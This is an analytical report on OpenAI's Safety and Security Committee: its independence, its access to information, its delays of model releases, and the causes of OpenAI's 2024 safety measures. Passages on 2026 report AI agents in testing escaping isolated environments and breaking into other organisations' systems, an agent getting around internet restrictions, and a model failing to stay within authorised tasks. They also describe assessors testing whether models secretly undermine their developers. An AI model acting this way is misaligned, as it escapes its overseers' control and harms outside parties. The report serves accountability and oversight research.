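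Christiano is not a complete outsider, since he worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company that the nonprofit oversees. Christiano urged people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", so his appointment should not settle the question of independence.

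The September announcement made "company leadership" responsible for briefing the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. Relying on leadership for this information is the committee's greatest weakness, because directors cannot object to a problem they have not heard about.

OpenAI's earlier directors had run into this difficulty. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that the joint committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Harrison Dupré reported that Murati testified to a similar false assurance, which Altman gave her when she was his chief technology officer. A power to delay releases would not have helped someone who believed him in either case.

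The committee does have other sources of information. OpenAI promised it regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behaved after release, as well as "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. Under the 2023 framework, the Preparedness team sent its monthly report to both the board and management, so directors could compare it with what the chief executive said.

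How well this works depends on details that OpenAI did not give, such as whether the directors can meet safety staff without their managers present, and whether they read the original test results or a summary approved by an executive. In May, the heads of the safety teams served on the committee with the directors. By September, the employees had been removed, and the directors had to ask to see them. That doesn't mean the earlier committee was better informed, because Altman also served on it and the employees may have spoken less freely in front of him.

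OpenAI did not mention any staff or budget for the committee in September. In May it had written that "OpenAI will retain and consult" the outside experts, which suggests that the company, not the committee, hired them. The committee's four part-time directors cannot repeat a technical evaluation themselves. Without analysts or money to hire them, the directors can question management's evidence but will struggle to produce their own.

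The 2023 framework offered a partial remedy by letting the board ask for independent auditors to check safety test results. But these audits followed the normal decision process, in which management had the final say unless the board overruled it.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four more outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models from inside the company. Their work will give the committee evidence that management did not prepare if they can report to it directly, but it will change little for the directors if the findings go to management first.

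### What OpenAI published of the review

The September post is the main public account of what the committee did in its 90 days. OpenAI listed the areas in which it was adopting recommendations, but not the problems that led to them. It did not say whether the committee had found any safeguard inadequate, whether its members had disagreed, or whether the board had rejected any recommendations.

Some secrecy was justified, because a detailed list of weaknesses in OpenAI's computer security would have helped anyone trying to steal its models. Answering most questions about how the company makes decisions would not carry that risk. For instance, OpenAI would not have helped hackers by disclosing whether the committee thought safety teams had enough time to test GPT-4o.

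The gap makes the review hard to assess. A recommendation to hire more security staff might have followed from a serious failure or from a routine wish to expand. The published recommendations could have come from a committee that asked management hard questions and received good answers, or from one that approved plans managers had already made. The second would be unsurprising, since so many of those managers were members.

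### The review of o1

As an example of the committee's work, OpenAI wrote that the committee had examined the criteria the company used to decide whether o1 was fit for launch and the results of the model's safety evaluations. The full board had also reviewed the safety assessment.

OpenAI had released o1-preview on 12 September, four days before the announcement, and in the announcement it still described the independent committee in the future tense. The committee that reviewed o1 was therefore presumably the old one, which included Altman, so that review is weak evidence of how Kolter's committee would behave.

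Even if the new committee had reviewed a model and approved it, the approval would have been weak evidence of independence, because a strict committee and a compliant one would both approve a safe model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict committee delays one model in ten and a compliant committee never delays any. Someone who initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely should lower the chance that the committee is strict from 50% to about 47% after one approval. A single delay would raise it to 100%.

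Real committees are more complicated, and they might refuse for other reasons. But a refusal would show that the directors had enough information to find a problem, that they would accept a delay, and that management obeyed them. The approval of o1 didn't test any of these things, though the institutes' later results gave little reason to think the approval was wrong.

A committee can also have influence without refusing anything. Its members might ask for another test before they see the final results, or staff might fix a problem because they expect the members to ask about it. A committee that did this well would rarely need to delay a launch, and frequent refusals might mean that staff kept proposing models that were not ready. OpenAI published only that the o1 review had taken place. It did not publish what the committee asked for or what changed as a result, which could have shown whether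 the committee had this kind of influence.

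## Has the committee delayed a model since 2024?

The committee has formally asked for a delay twice, according to May 2026 testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee had the authority to delay releases, and Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that it has used that authority. The models, dates and lengths of the delays are not public. OpenAI's main safety decisions of 2026 are also hard to trace to the committee, because the company announced them in its own name.

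### Kolter's testimony

Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, quoted Kolter as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, quoted him at greater length, including his statement that "in many other times as well" the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

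Under the Preparedness Framework, a launch can go ahead unless the committee steps in. Kolter's mention of a "final review" may mean that staff hold a launch until the committee has finished its review, which would be stricter than the written procedure.

Kolter spoke of requests, though, and management apparently agreed to them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what would have happened if management had refused. Executives may have agreed because they respect the committee, or because it asked for little. If the committee had asked OpenAI to hold one model for two days while staff finished a report, and another for three months while they repaired a safeguard, Kolter could have described either as a formal request for a delay, but only the three-month wait would have hurt the company much.

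Both requests probably came after the committee became independent, since the earlier version existed for less than four months, but this isn't certain without dates. As chair, Kolter had an interest in presenting the committee as effective. However, he was under oath, and colleagues could have contradicted him if he had invented a delay.

Kolter also described the staff the committee depends on. He said about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, in separate teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, and the written rules for how models should behave. Some of the former Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams' research continued elsewhere in the company. At the same trial, Rosie Campbell worried that the directors who arrived after Altman's reinstatement lacked safety experience. Kolter's background partly addresses that concern.

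The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Deutsche Welle reporter Hairsine described the jury as advisory, so its verdict guides the judge but does not bind her. The jury did not rule on the committee. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

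### What the attorneys general secured

By the time Kolter testified, the committee's powers rested on more than OpenAI's own announcements. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors and received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

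California's attorney general supervises charities' assets and Delaware's supervises Delaware corporations, so both reviewed the plan. Neither blocked it, but both obtained conditions. The most detailed public version of those conditions is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October.

Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the Foundation, not OpenAI Group PBC. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model's risk falls below the thresholds at which OpenAI's own rules would stop a launch. These terms largely settle what OpenAI meant in 2024 by saying the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". The committee can halt a release without the board's agreement, though the memorandum leaves open whether the board could then reverse the decision.

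OpenAI also agreed that the Foundation and the corporation would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. That is stronger than the oversight role in the Preparedness Framework, but the contract is not public. Not For Private Gain also pointed out that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a safety or security action. Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether running a hacking test with weak monitoring or signing a contract with the Pentagon does.

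Kolter told reporters that the agreements largely confirmed authority his committee already had, according to Fortune (2025). The wording supports him, since OpenAI described the approval right as "consistent with current practice" and the memorandum refers to a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, the day before it announced the independent committee.

The larger change was that the Foundation must now notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. Disputes over the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco.

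The memorandum also requires the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. If delaying a model would cost $1 billion in sales, they may not count this as a reason to release it. They could still argue that a delay would harm the mission, for example by letting a less careful competitor get ahead, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether they were sincere. The committee is part of a charity, the Foundation, but the Foundation's own wealth depends on the corporation, in which its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

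As chair of the committee, Kolter must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the corporation's. He can attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees but cannot vote, and he receives the same information about AI safety as its directors. This access helps him only as far as management keeps those directors informed.

Most of Kolter's fellow directors sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the corporation. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had one year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not also on the corporation's board. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found that Kolter was still the only one. The other members of his committee were therefore also directors of the company they were supposed to restrain. Meanwhile, OpenAI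 had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, to both boards.

The terms also gave the committee, which had no staff, a way to get some. OpenAI Group PBC must give the Foundation the employees, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, the committee could therefore have its own analysts. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the corporation, although the Foundation had hired people to run its grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive.

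### Who decided to slow down in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation. It is unknown whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

These agents did their damage before OpenAI had released the models behind them, so the committee's power to delay a launch could not have helped. Its power to approve safety decisions might have helped, because the memorandum covers "model development" as well as deployment. That depends partly on whether OpenAI thinks the conditions of an internal test need the committee's approval.

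On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios attributed the decision to the company and did not specify whether management or the committee made it.

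If the framework required the slowdown, nobody at OpenAI had much choice once the test results came in. But by default, management still judges whether the results are serious enough to require it, and later whether the new safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement. It is not publicly known whether the committee approved the release. Releasing a model with critical hacking abilities is clearly a matter of safety and security, so the committee should have had to approve it under the terms agreed with California. Either the committee approved the release, or the approval right does not work as the memorandum suggests.

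The committee may also share responsibility for a gap in the framework, since OpenAI gave it the right to approve such rules in 2024. The April 2025 version did not specify what safeguards a model with critical abilities would need, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was now improvising those safeguards for Astra. The group also noted that the framework was 17 months old, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, and that it did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. In August OpenAI conceded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

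OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. It mainly covers models customers use, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models OpenAI runs internally. The committee is therefore one of the few bodies with formal authority over a dangerous model while it is still inside the company.

It is also unclear whether the committee was behind the training pauses. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks to install new security controls, which would add an average of 20% to the computing cost of some parts of training (Fortune, 2026). The company told reporters that the controls were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI described all this as its own decision, which leaves open whether the committee ordered the pause, approved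 it or heard about it afterwards.

The same is true of two decisions reported in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was again pausing the training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. The committee exists to stop launches like this one. But the reports attributed the decisions to OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the committee refused to approve the model or management withdrew it. Kolter had testified four months earlier, so GPT-6.1 Astra cannot be one of his two cases.

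### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Christiano's appointment in September is the easiest of the year's events to attribute. The OpenAI Foundation announced it, so the nonprofit made the decision, though it did not say who had proposed him. Like Kolter, he has a seat on the Foundation's board but not on the corporation's.

Christiano's appointment gave the Foundation a second director who did not sit on both boards, seven weeks before Delaware's deadline. California's condition was slightly different, asking that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. Strictly, "current" might mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, but Christiano's appointment serves the same purpose.

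He also brought technical knowledge that few company directors have. He had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI and worked on the method of training chatbots from human ratings. When he joined the board, Christiano put the loss-of-control risk he had warned of at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He described these figures as rough personal beliefs, not the output of a model. He expected companies to be able to automate AI research within several months to several years, and feared that progress would then be too fast for people to control.

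Christiano listed "slowing development as necessary" among the things a developer could do about this. A committee member who holds this view is more likely than most to ask for a delay. He also wrote that the other members and OpenAI's leaders were taking the issues seriously, but he was just joining the committee and had not yet worked with them on it.

Christiano kept his post as an adviser at CAISI, where he has to stay out of all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. This avoids a conflict of interest, but the government's testers lose his help on the work he knows best.

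### Does a quiet record mean the committee is working?

Kolter described many more delays caused by the committee's requests for data than by its formal requests to wait. This is a good reason to think the committee exerts most of its influence by asking questions. If so, having made only two formal requests doesn't show that the committee is weak, because its questions had usually made a formal request unnecessary.

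However, a weak committee could have much the same record, because it might also ask for a few more days when management didn't mind waiting. Kolter's testimony makes it unlikely that the committee approves everything without question, but it does not show that the committee has ever stopped something OpenAI's executives badly wanted to do.

For each delay, it would be very useful to know which model was delayed, for how long, why, and what OpenAI changed before releasing it. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose, in the first annual public report that the memorandum requires, when and how the committee had used its powers. It also asked for the September 2024 board resolution and the contract terms that define the approval right.

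Even California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who negotiated the memorandum, says he cannot get the information he needs. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He named both the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). In the complaint, he accused the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

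OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major developer had found, and that it would keep sharing information with his office. No court has tested his allegations. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The case could also bring out documents about what the committee knew, which the memorandum has not guaranteed him. The memorandum gives his office regular meetings with the corporation's senior staff and with the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee, but does not mention meetings with the Safety and Security Committee.

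The committee's access to information came into question in October, when Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI had apparently dismissed the three for sharing information improperly while working with outside safety groups. They replied that they had acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time. Whoever is right about the dismissals, the committee will hear less if employees are afraid to talk.

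### What the embedded assessors can check

OpenAI signed its agreements with the four embedded assessors on 16 November, the day Bonta sued. The assessors' public reports could give outsiders evidence that does not come from OpenAI's management or directors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between AI companies and the Trump administration.

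The terms differ a great deal between the four. The details come mostly from the agreements and announcements quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, as the magazine disclosed.)

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
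|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI selects the staff they can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding a model for good results) | METR sets its own priorities, but within this one run; a wider study of monitoring still needs an agreement |
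| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

Apollo's researchers will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that hard tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The team will receive unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. It could not do most of this work with only the public version of a model.

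OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Employees' statements are harder to use. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off during a dangerous test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that it declined, so they at least know something is missing.

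On 12 September, Altman had promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. thezvi welcomed the four projects but concluded that they fell well short of this promise, because the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's study would be narrower than METR had proposed, and argued that it had to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Those concerns are a fair reason to withhold some files, but a weaker one for choosing which employees an assessor may interview.

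Even the limited terms give the assessors more time than outsiders had before. Mother Jones reported that two METR researchers and a colleague from another organisation spent only six days on site after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

As thezvi pointed out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They therefore will not establish whether the committee approved Astra or what it asked for first. Transluce may come closest to that question in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan a further study of about eight weeks. Transluce would receive information on how test results influence the decision to release a model.

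## Did the departures cause these measures?

OpenAI announced all four measures within 125 days of losing Sutskever and Leike, and many people took them as a response. Morris, for example, reported that the new committee followed the two men's exits and the end of their team. The order of events fits that account, but much else happened to OpenAI in those months that could also explain the measures. Strong evidence suggests that press reports about the exit agreements led the company to release former staff. The uproar of May 2024 probably also affected when it formed the committee. Little evidence suggests that the resignations led to government testing.

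### Three causes under one name

"Staff turmoil" can mean the resignations of 14 May and Leike's public criticism three days later. It can also mean the disclosure of the exit agreements, which Vox reported on 17 May and backed up with leaked documents on 22 May, or anger among the employees who stayed.

The resignations, the leaked contract and employees' anger would each have put pressure on OpenAI in a different way. When a researcher resigns, the company loses their work, and if they explain why they left, outsiders can repeat the criticism. Lawyers, senators and reporters can ask about specific terms in a leaked contract. Angry employees can threaten to leave, and Altman knew how well that could work because the same threat had brought him back in November 2023. The departures also strengthened competitors. By August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), Leike and Schulman had gone to Anthropic,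 and Sutskever had founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

The three causes are also connected. Piper began her first Vox article with the resignations and the "radio silence" of people who had left, and offered the exit agreement as the explanation, so she was answering a question that the resignations had already raised for readers. But much of her evidence came from the earlier, less famous departure of Kokotajlo, who had quit in April. He had said publicly that he gave up his equity to avoid signing, so she could name someone who had faced that choice. If he had signed, as most of the others did, he could not have told anyone that the agreement existed.

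### How to test for a cause

An event caused a measure, in the sense that matters here, if without it OpenAI would not have taken the measure, or would have taken it later or in a weaker form. Nobody can rerun 2024 to find out, but five comparisons help:

- which came first, and by how long
- what reason OpenAI gave
- who had asked for the measure
- what OpenAI was already doing about it
- what would probably have happened without the departures

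A causal claim is "documented" if statements or records from the time connect the event to the measure. It is "probable" if most of the comparisons favour it and no other cause explains the facts at least as well. It is "possible" if it fits the facts but another cause fits them about equally well, and "unsupported" if the order of events is almost the only evidence for it.

| Measure | Date in 2024 | Days after the resignations | A closer event | OpenAI's stated reason |
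|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of former staff | 23 May | 9 | Vox's first report, 6 days earlier | The old terms did not reflect its values |
| Safety and Security Committee | 28 May | 14 | Safety commitments in Seoul, 7 days earlier | It was training a new frontier model |
| Promise of early access for government testers | 1 August | 79 | The senators' letter, 10 days earlier | To advance the science of evaluating AI |
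| Independent committee | 16 September | 125 | End of the 90-day review period, 21 days earlier | The committee's own recommendations |

OpenAI did not cite the resignations as its reason for any of the four measures. This is weak evidence that the resignations did not cause them, since few companies would announce that their critics had forced them to act.

### The release of former staff

The provision that threatened departing employees' equity dated from 2019, according to Kwon's message to staff. Many people left in the following years, including the group that founded Anthropic, who left over safety concerns according to *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024). That group's departure was a larger loss of safety-minded staff than the two resignations of May 2024, but OpenAI kept the provision. OpenAI also left it in place in March 2024, when the new board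 rewrote its governance guidelines and set up a whistleblower hotline. It dropped the terms within six days after Vox published them.

Neither Sutskever nor Leike had asked OpenAI to change its exit papers. Leike's posts were about priorities, computing power and safety culture, and OpenAI could have addressed all his complaints without changing the papers. The resignations therefore mattered to this change mainly because they drew attention to the silence of former staff.

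The best evidence that OpenAI acted on its own initiative is Kwon's statement that his team had "caught" the provision about a month earlier. The company also gave an earlier date, February, and said it began changing the paperwork in April. But exit papers dated 29 April still had the lifelong ban on criticism. Even if OpenAI was already preparing a correction, it would probably have covered only the threat to equity and the papers for future leavers. Nothing in Kwon's message or Altman's apology suggests that OpenAI had planned to write to hundreds of former employees and release them from contracts they had already signed.

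Staff anger probably helps explain why OpenAI moved from Altman's apology on 18 May, which invited worried former employees to contact him, to a general release five days later. Vox reported that the first article had caused a "firestorm" inside the company. A source told Bloomberg that some employees accepted confidentiality terms as normal but objected to tying a ban on criticism to their shares. Staff had a personal interest because they would receive the same papers when they left.

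The staff meeting of 22 May is the best evidence of their influence. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book of that name, describes outraged employees and leaders who claimed, unconvincingly, not to have known about the provision. At the meeting they promised to fix it. OpenAI's statement to Vox that evening began "As we shared with employees today", so the company told its current staff about the release before it told most of the people it was releasing. (The guide is not fully reliable. It has the actor Scarlett Johansson suing OpenAI over a ChatGPT voice that resembled hers, but she only had lawyers write to the company.)

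The same day, however, Vox published the leaked documents with the executives' signatures. OpenAI may have widened its offer because of the staff, the documents or both, and the order of events that day doesn't show which. Press coverage alone could have led to the same result if the company feared more leaks. It also gave the staff much of their reason to be angry, since most of them would not otherwise have seen the exit papers until they left.

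### What Anthropic did about its own terms

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it had also used nondisparagement terms but had not lost the heads of its safety research. It had been hiring people who left OpenAI.

In July 2024 one of Anthropic's founders acknowledged that the company had put such terms in its standard severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's memo. Anyone who had signed could now say so, and the company would not enforce the clause against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. Like OpenAI, it kept its mutual agreements in force.

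Anthropic's case was less serious than OpenAI's. Anthropic said it had never tied the clause to vested equity, so former employees who spoke out had not risked losing what they had already earned. But its account was not entirely frank either. The founder regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal them, and a critic replied that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade it.

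Anthropic's change suggests that public attention to such clauses could be enough to make a company drop them, even without a wave of resignations. Its founder said instead that routine use of the clauses conflicted with the company's mission. That explanation may be sincere, but it came two weeks after the scandal at OpenAI began, when the mission was already several years old.

The resignations may still have contributed, even given the comparison with Anthropic. Anthropic was reacting to a public argument that had started at OpenAI, when people asked why its researchers had left.

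### The committee and the crowded fortnight before it

In its announcement of 28 May, OpenAI did not mention anyone who had left. It wrote that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, and it came closest to acknowledging its critics when it added, "we welcome a robust debate at this important moment".

The new model is a reasonable ground for closer oversight, but it does little to explain why the board formed the committee when it did. OpenAI had trained and released GPT-4 and GPT-4o without such a committee, and the Preparedness Framework already covered models in training. A model that has just started training is usually months from release, so the new committee could still have reviewed this one if the board had waited until July.

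Something that spring probably led the board to form the committee sooner. If OpenAI had been going to form one at some point in the following year anyway, with every date equally likely, the chance of its doing so in the first 14 days after the resignations would have been 14 in 365, or about 4%. But the calculation doesn't show that the resignations were the cause, because so much else happened in the same two weeks.

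Goldman listed several troubles that became public at almost the same time: Johansson complained about the voice, Vox revealed the exit terms, and Fortune reported that the Superalignment team had never received its promised computing power. Daniel Newman, an analyst she interviewed, saw "one significant issue after another" emerging. Goldman pointed out that Altman also had to think about regulators, public opinion and Microsoft, which was reducing its dependence on OpenAI by investing in other AI companies. A safety committee could have reassured regulators, the public or Microsoft.

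Other details suggest that the committee was a quick response. On 18 May, Altman and Brockman answered Leike at length without mentioning a committee. If the board had already settled on one, mentioning it would have been their best reply, although they may have been waiting for a vote. The final list of members must also date from after the resignations, since Pachocki sat on the committee as chief scientist, a job he held only because Sutskever had left.

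Nobody who resigned had publicly asked for a board committee. Krueger came closest, because a committee might provide the accountability she wanted, but she announced her departure only six days before OpenAI formed it. With the committee, OpenAI could respond to the general charge that it was neglecting safety without meeting any of the departing employees' specific requests. The committee therefore looks more like a response to public criticism than an attempt to win back the critics.

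### Was it already coming?

The board changes of March 2024 are one reason to think that OpenAI might have formed the committee without the resignations. That month, the board added three directors and created several committees, so it was evidently already assigning particular subjects to small groups of directors. Seligman, one of the new directors, was on the safety committee by the end of May.

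The same changes can also be read as evidence that the departures did lead to the later measures. In March the directors had a good opportunity to create a safety committee, but they created other committees instead. WilmerHale had just told them that safety concerns were not behind Altman's dismissal, which may have made a safety committee seem less urgent. Unless they had always planned to create one later, something changed their minds between March and late May.

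The Seoul summit is another possible cause. OpenAI and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there on 21 May. They promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, to publish before the next summit a framework for keeping their models below that level, and to maintain internal systems of accountability. A board committee is an obvious way to keep the last promise, and OpenAI mentioned its committee in an update on its voluntary commitments published before the Paris summit of February 2025.

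The Seoul commitments explain the committee's focus on safety better than they explain how quickly OpenAI created it. Companies that signed them had until the Paris summit to publish their safety frameworks and did not have to create a board committee. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed, and none of them is known to have announced a board safety committee that month. OpenAI had the same international obligations, but it was also dealing with the departures of safety staff over the previous two weeks.

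### What the directors said about their motives

Two days after OpenAI announced the committee, Taylor and fellow board member Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, defended the company in The Economist. They were answering Toner and McCauley, who had argued there that AI companies must not govern themselves. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors* (2024), Taylor and Summers wrote that "the board is taking commensurate steps to ensure safety and security" and cited the new committee and OpenAI's commitments to the White House.

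The directors' reply is the closest thing to a public statement of the board's motives. It shows that within 48 hours they were using the committee as evidence that OpenAI could oversee itself. They may have formed it for that purpose, or it may just have been the newest example they had when they needed to reply.

Taylor and Summers also wrote that in six months they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". If they believed this, they would not have seen the resignations as a sign that the board was missing information, though they could still have wanted to reassure other people. A board that thinks it has a reputation problem will probably design a different committee from one that thinks its chief executive is misleading it. The first version of the committee, which included Altman, suits a reputation problem.

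Musk's lawsuit brought into court several people who might know why the board formed the committee. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* lists Taylor, Brockman and Sutskever among the witnesses, and Altman also testified. The questioning Axios described was about Altman's honesty and who had tried to take control of OpenAI, and it does not explain the board's decision. No minutes or messages that would explain it are publicly known.

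According to SuperSummary's summary of Hao's book, Murati, Brockman and Pachocki begged Sutskever to come back as the controversies grew, but OpenAI withdrew the offer the next day. If this is right, three of the company's leaders thought the loss serious enough to try to reverse it. But Hao also argues that OpenAI did not stop to reflect during what she calls the "Omnicrisis", and expected the trouble to pass. A company with that expectation might well form a committee to help the trouble pass, without thinking the criticism was valid.

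### The promise of government testing

The departures are linked to the testing promise through the senators' letter. Senator Schatz's office published the letter with its footnotes, which show what news prompted the senators to write. They began by citing five press reports, including Vox's article about the resignations of Sutskever and Leike. The others were about the employees who signed the open letter in June, the complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the rushed testing of GPT-4o, and a hacker who had broken into OpenAI's systems.

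The departures and the other disclosures helped to bring about the senators' letter. But when the senators asked for government testing of the next model, they cited a different article, a Politico piece about former British prime minister Rishi Sunak and the British institute's testing of AI. They also asked OpenAI for evidence that it was keeping its 2023 promises to the White House, which included outside testing. Governments had wanted access to unreleased models since well before May 2024.

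OpenAI's talks with the US AI Safety Institute had probably begun before the senators sent their letter. The letter may well have affected when Altman spoke about the talks, because he replied to several of the senators' other concerns in the same post. He treated the testing agreement as part of his answer to critics, even if he had not sought it for that reason.

Anthropic is again the best comparison. It signed the same kind of memorandum with the institute, announced on the same day, and had no comparable wave of departures. A company could therefore sign such an agreement without first losing many of its staff.

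There is no sign that OpenAI's leaders were more reluctant than Anthropic's to sign the agreement. If they had been, the departures might still have been necessary to get them to sign. But OpenAI had made a similar promise to Britain in 2023, before any of the 2024 departures, and it gave up little by signing an agreement that could not stop a release.

### California's bill as a rival cause

A California bill gave OpenAI another reason to welcome federal testers. SB 1047, which the state senate passed on 21 May 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, submit to outside audits and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued developers. In August, OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter signed by Kwon, who argued that rules on the risks of these models should come from the federal government rather than the states.

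A voluntary agreement with a federal institute fitted that argument well. The institute announced the agreement on 29 August, during the bill's final days in the legislature. Altman welcomed the agreement and wrote that it was important for testing to happen at the national level. He did not name the bill, but most people following AI policy that week would have had it in mind.

This makes SB 1047 a more convincing explanation than the resignations for how OpenAI presented the agreement. It is a weaker explanation for the agreement itself, because the federal institute would have wanted access whether or not California was legislating. Anthropic also signed with the institute, even though it took a different position on the bill. It had asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

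OpenAI made its committee independent on 16 September, while the governor was considering SB 1047, which he vetoed on 29 September. An example of self-regulation may have been welcome at the time. But the bill did not require a board committee, and OpenAI is not known to have cited its committee as a reason to veto the bill.

### Why the committee became independent

In September, four months after the resignations, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) listed the committee's recommendations, the first of which was to establish independent governance. By the company's account, the committee itself proposed this reform. If so, Altman and his staff took part in a review that recommended removing them from the committee. That is possible, but it raises the question of who suggested the change.

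Critics had objected to the insiders from the start, and in July the senators had asked about a role for independent experts. The September change addressed the critics' objection directly and the senators' question in part. Unlike in May, OpenAI did roughly what outsiders had asked for, so their criticism explains the change better than the resignations do.

The resignations could have contributed indirectly, because there would have been no committee to reform if OpenAI had not formed one in May. But this explanation has two steps, and the chance that both hold is lower than the chance of either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 65% chance that the resignations led OpenAI to form the first committee and, if they did, a 60% chance that OpenAI would not otherwise have had an independent committee by that autumn. The chance that the resignations led to the independent committee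 by this route is then 65% of 60%, or 39%, even though each step is more likely than not.

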